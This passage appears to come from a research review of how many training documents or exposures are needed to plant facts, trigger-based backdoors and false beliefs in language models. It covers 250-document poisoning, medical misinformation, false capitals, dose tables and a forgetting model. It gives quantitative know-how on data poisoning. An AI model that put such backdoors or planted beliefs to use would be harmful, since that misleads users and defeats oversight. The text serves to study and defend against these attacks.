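Early work on how many exposures a fact needs used invented facts, which no true statement contradicts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of up to 10 million invented people and measured how many bits of information the models stored. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, compared with about 1 bit after 100 exposures. With 1,000 exposures, any model learned nearly all the facts if they amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter.

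These figures apply to models filled to capacity with facts, so they don't establish a minimum for one fact. A model with plenty of spare capacity might learn a single biography from far fewer than 100 exposures.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each exposure to a fact raised the probability the model assigned to it, and that later training without the fact partly reversed the gain. Forgetting followed a power law, so it was fast at first and then slowed. Models forgot faster when the training data contained duplicates, and more slowly when trained with larger batches. Bordt and Pawelczyk took the invented texts for their pretraining run from this study.

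A simplified calculation shows why forgetting matters for the dose. Suppose that each exposure adds δ to the log-probability of a planted text, and that a fraction r of any gain survives until the next exposure. Just after exposure number n, the total gain is:

gain = δ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is very close to 1, the gain is about nδ, so it grows in proportion to the number of exposures. If r is well below 1, the gain soon levels off at δ / (1 − r), and further exposures only replace what the model has forgotten. The interval between exposures then matters more than their number, and a larger corpus makes the interval longer. Real forgetting slows over time, so a constant r is only an approximation.

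### What else changes the required dose

Larger models need fewer exposures. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models the probability of recalling a fact as an S-shaped function of the model's size P and the topic's frequency S. Recall reaches 50% when:

log₁₀ S = −(α log₁₀ P + γ) / β

α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. If α and β are positive, the required frequency falls as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues also found a power law relating model size to the frequency at which their models began to learn facts.

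The numerical precision used in training also matters. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compared models trained with 4-bit numbers to models trained with the more usual 16-bit numbers. On natural text, the 4-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall (95% interval 1.35 to 1.71). Both kinds of model recalled facts that had appeared 256 times, so the difference mainly affected rarer facts.

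More exposures do not always improve recall. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued pretraining a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 100 passes over the same documents. Recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model kept getting better at predicting the text. Models also learned new facts about a subject more readily if it had been common in their original pretraining, and they never learned some facts about rare subjects.

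*LMEnt* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model recalled frequent facts better, but that even among true facts, frequency alone did not determine which ones it learned and forgot. When a fact first appears and how the text refers to its subject may also matter.

### A near-constant number of documents

The best-known dose experiment is by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. This worked with 250 documents at every model and corpus size, but failed with 100.

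Because 100 documents were always too few and 250 were always enough, the number needed can't have varied by more than a factor of 2.5. If success required a fixed share of tokens, the largest corpus would have needed about 43 times as many documents as the smallest. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest.

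The number of planted examples also predicted success in other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had seen the same number of planted examples responded similarly, even though the share of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

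This behavior depends on a trigger that rarely or never occurs in the rest of the corpus, so ordinary text doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. A false belief about the capital of France is different, because every sentence that names Paris as the capital contradicts it. The result therefore can't show that 250 documents would change a model's answer about a well-known fact. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behavior survives realistic post-training, and they found that further training on ordinary text slowly weakened it.

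### Medical misinformation as a share of tokens

Alber, Yang and colleagues measured something closer to a false belief in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make models more likely to produce harmful medical errors, without any trigger. Clinicians judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage.

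That share doesn't give a count for any single false claim, and the amount of true text about a claim can vary widely by topic. Alber and colleagues counted mentions in the Pile and found that depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical topics, while some drug names are rare. A few hundred false documents could outnumber the true ones about an obscure drug but be a tiny fraction of those about blood pressure. It is also easier to increase harmful errors than to reverse an answer, since a model can become less accurate while still usually giving the true version.

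Zhang and colleagues planted more specific claims in their pretraining runs, using about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data, for each factual or product comparison. They tested shares as low as 0.0001% only for an attack that makes the model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger, and the effect of that attack survived post-training at 0.001%. The smallest share needed to produce their false answers is therefore unknown.

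### The doses side by side

Token shares in the table are for all the planted facts in a run combined, unless noted otherwise. "Exposures" includes repeated passes. A dash means the study doesn't give a single figure for that quantity.

| Study | Stage | Model size (parameters) | Dose | Token share | Competing true text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck and Shepard | Pretraining | 124 million | 1 exposure | 0.000008% | Almost none | No detectable memory of the false passage at the end |
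| Wei and colleagues (Hubble) | Pretraining | 8 billion | 16 copies | 0.000002% for one text | None | Nearly 100% recall with the rest of the biography in the prompt |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Pretraining | 1 to 500 million | 1,000 exposures per fact | Nearly all | None | Nearly complete recall if capacity allows |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | Pretraining | 1.5 billion | Roughly 13,000 to 22,000 paraphrases per text | 0.012% for four texts | None | 25% of questions correct |
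| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | None | Triggered gibberish |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 604 million to 7 billion | – | 0.1% for 100 comparisons | Ordinary web text | Planted answers more likely, even after post-training |
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | – | – | 0.001% | Medical text in the Pile | More harmful errors |
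| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 0.5 to 7 billion | About 450 false texts per fact | About 50% | About 450 true texts per fact | 27% to 33% of written answers false |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 1,500 exposures per fact | 21% | 1,395 true exposures per fact | False capital preferred in 55% of direct probes |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 3,000 exposures per fact | 35% | 1,395 true exposures per fact | 100% of direct probes; 6% to 21% of games |
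| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining | 8 and 9 billion | 128 exposures per fact | 2% to 6% (estimated) | None at this stage | 100% of direct probes; 1% to 9% of games |
| Slocum and colleagues | SDF | 70 billion | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | About half of the documents | Little at this stage | Models begin to adopt the claim |

Some comparisons across rows are misleading. Hubble's model needed 16 copies, while Bordt and Pawelczyk used many thousands, although both studies invented their subjects. Hubble's prompt supplied the rest of the biography, whereas Bordt and Pawelczyk asked specific questions about texts that appeared in training only as paraphrases. They also probably used far more exposures than the minimum needed.

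### Whether count or share predicts adoption better

Neither token share nor the number of exposures accounts for every result in the table. Speck and Shepard's single passage had about five times the token share of Hubble's 16 copies, yet it left no detectable memory. Model size and timing may explain part of that, since their model was very small and the passage came early in training. The two smallest Qwen models adopted a false capital only about half the time after 1,500 exposures, while 128 were enough for Llama and Gemma.

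Experiments that vary one quantity within a single setup are more informative, but their results also conflict. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 to mention a chosen subject more often. A dataset with 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the effect was predicted by the share of planted examples rather than their number.

In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer someone called Michael in German. Mixing 500 planted examples into 100,000 ordinary ones had an effect, but mixing in 400 had none. When the size of the training set was fixed, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the planted share increased.

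The number of planted examples in each batch seemed to be part of the reason. With 500 planted examples and batches of 128, adding ordinary text weakened the effect once the average batch held fewer than one planted example. Batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced no German answers. But a minimum density per batch can't be the whole explanation, because with 1,500 planted examples the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even when the average batch held only 0.48 planted examples.

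The results may disagree because the planted texts conflict with different amounts of the other training data. A response to a rare trigger conflicts with little of it, so adding ordinary text weakens the response only a little. A general tendency, such as mentioning a certain subject, conflicts with every ordinary example that doesn't show it, so the ratio of planted to ordinary examples should matter more.

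### Squaring dilution with a near-constant count

Hubble's models memorized planted text less well when the corpus was five times as large. This seems to contradict the near-constant number of exposures a false fact needs, but there are several ways to reconcile the two results.

Hubble compared models of the same size, while Souly and colleagues mostly increased the model and the corpus together. Hubble's larger model needed only about a quarter as many copies of a biography as the smaller one, so increasing model size could offset much of the dilution from a larger corpus. But Souly and colleagues also trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the standard number of tokens, with similar results. Model size therefore can't fully explain the difference between the studies.

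The rate of forgetting may explain more of it. With the formula above and r = 0.999, 250 exposures give a gain of 221δ. In a corpus five times as large, the exposures are five times as far apart and the gain falls to 143δ. With r = 0.9, the larger corpus reduces the gain from 10δ to 2.4δ. If a behavior needs a gain of 100δ, it can appear in both corpora when forgetting is slow, so the required count looks nearly constant. A measure that records any change in the gain, like Hubble's loss, would still show the dilution.

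Triggered behaviors may well belong to the slow case, because later text rarely contains the trigger. All 250 documents also taught the same response, whereas each of Hubble's texts contained different details for the model to remember. No one has tested this explanation by measuring both outcomes in the same models.

### Competing statements about the same fact

When a model has already learned the true version, the ratio of false to true statements seems to predict adoption better than the number of false statements or their share of tokens. With 500 false and 465 true statements per country, Tian and Rizoiu's models were split almost evenly between the false and the true capital. With 1,000 false statements to 465 true ones, they favored the false capital on every direct probe. Churina and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of true and false texts, and the answers that gave either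 version were also close to evenly split.

The 128-exposure runs fit this pattern, because their new training text contained no true statements about the target countries. But Llama and Gemma also trained at four to seven times the learning rate of the smaller Qwen models, which weakens this evidence.

True statements from the original pretraining seem to have less influence than those in the current stage. All these models had learned that Paris is the capital of France before the experiments began, and a few hundred newer statements were enough to reverse their preference for the true answer. During pretraining, a model would keep seeing true and false statements together. If the balance between them matters there too, a false capital for France might need about as many statements as the true one has, far more than 250 documents would supply. An error about an obscure person might need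 only a handful. No published experiment has varied this balance for well-known facts during pretraining on web text.

### Recalling, preferring and using a false fact

The number of exposures needed also depends on what the model has to do with the fact. Recalling an invented detail takes the fewest, and the 16 copies in Hubble were enough for this with a helpful prompt.

A model needs more exposures to prefer a falsehood over a truth it already knows. When Tian and Rizoiu raised the number of false statements per country from 100 to 1,000, their smallest model's average preference for the false capital rose from 0.17 to 0.61, where 0.5 means equal support for the true and false capitals. In another run with about 90 false statements per country, the two smallest models never wrote a false capital in answer to 55 prompts. But the false statements had still affected them, raising the probability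 of the false answer's first token from less than 1% to about 13%.

A false story about a less familiar event may need less text. In the bushfire experiment, one model trained on 25 false passages asserted arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers, and its counterpart trained on 100 passages did so in 5 of 12. The smaller set clearly worked, but a single pair of runs can't establish that the extra passages were useless.

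A model needs even more exposures to use a false fact in another task, and the effect grows slowly as exposures increase. Doubling the false statements from 500 to 1,000 per country raised the smallest model's preference for the false capital from 55% to 100% of direct probes, but raised the adoption effect in the capital-guessing game only from 11.6 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemma already preferred the false capital in 100% of direct probes after 128 exposures. Its adoption effect in the game was 6 points with 128 exposures, 10 points with 1,000 statements and 17 points with 4,000, although the 128-exposure run used different training settings.

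Training on more documents per false claim can also make a model more likely to accept other claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on 40 false claims, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each, then tested it on different claims placed in the prompt. The model accepted the claim without citing the prompt in 21% of answers with 1 or 10 documents per claim, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, compared with 8% for the original model. The documents had taught it a general habit of accepting claims it was given, so these figures don't show how many exposures any one claim needs.

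For use in other tasks, the variety of the texts may matter as much as their number, as the SDF experiments suggest.
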